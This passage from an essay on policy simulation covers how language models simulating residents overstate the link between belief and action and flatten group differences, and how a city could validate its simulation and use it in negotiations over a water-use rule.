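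That instruction also made the language models overstate even more how consistent people's actions are with their beliefs, which matters for any simulation driven by values. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11). In the models' answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when they were instructed to reason from values. Hand-written agents may share this fault, since environmentalist households in the Barcelona model never drop a good habit on their own, although they can copy a worse one from other households.

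The three models in this test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and are now old, and current models may well predict effects better. But realistic-looking answers wouldn't show that they do. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a more suitable check, a benchmark that reconstructs published experiments and tests whether simulated participants reproduce each reported effect. A city could run the same check on past policies similar to the one it is considering, preferably ones the model didn't encounter in training.

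Simulated people should also differ from each other as much as real people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a study in which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared 3,200 people across 16 identities with language models told to answer as people with those identities. They warn that the models can misportray groups and flatten the differences within them. In a city's simulation, for example, all the tenants could accept a rule that a third of real tenants would fight.

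### Negotiating with an imperfect simulation

Defenders of policy simulation can reply that it has uses besides exact prediction. Noriega and Plaza distinguish an "epistemic" use, exploring what a policy would do, from a "rhetorical" use, helping stakeholders agree. People have to state their goals and assumptions to build a simulation, and the results can draw attention to consequences nobody had considered.

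The example of the subsidy and the mandate supports this reply, because the simulation can help the city choose a rule without accurately forecasting water use in ten years. Tenants and landlords arguing about fairness could discover that they disagree about a fact, namely whether landlords would raise rents. The city can run the simulation under both assumptions. If the same rule does best either way, the stakeholders can adopt it without settling the question. If not, they can investigate whether rents would rise, or add a limit on rent increases to the mandate.

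A bad model is still a problem, though, because negotiators rely on the simulation to include the reactions that matter and to get the direction of effects right. A landlord who accepts a compromise because of a wrong forecast has reason to feel cheated. A polished simulation may also persuade people more than its evidence justifies, particularly if only one side can afford to build one. It would help to show ranges instead of single numbers and to let every group change the assumptions and rerun the model.

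Noriega and colleagues also suggest keeping the simulation after the city adopts a rule and comparing the forecast with what happens. A gap may mean that the simulation is wrong, that officials applied the rule badly, or that conditions changed. The city could help separate these causes by first introducing the rule in a few randomly chosen districts. If water use falls by 15% there and by 6% elsewhere, the rule's effect is probably nearer 9 percentage points than 15, and the designers can correct the simulated households before the city extends the rule to the other districts.
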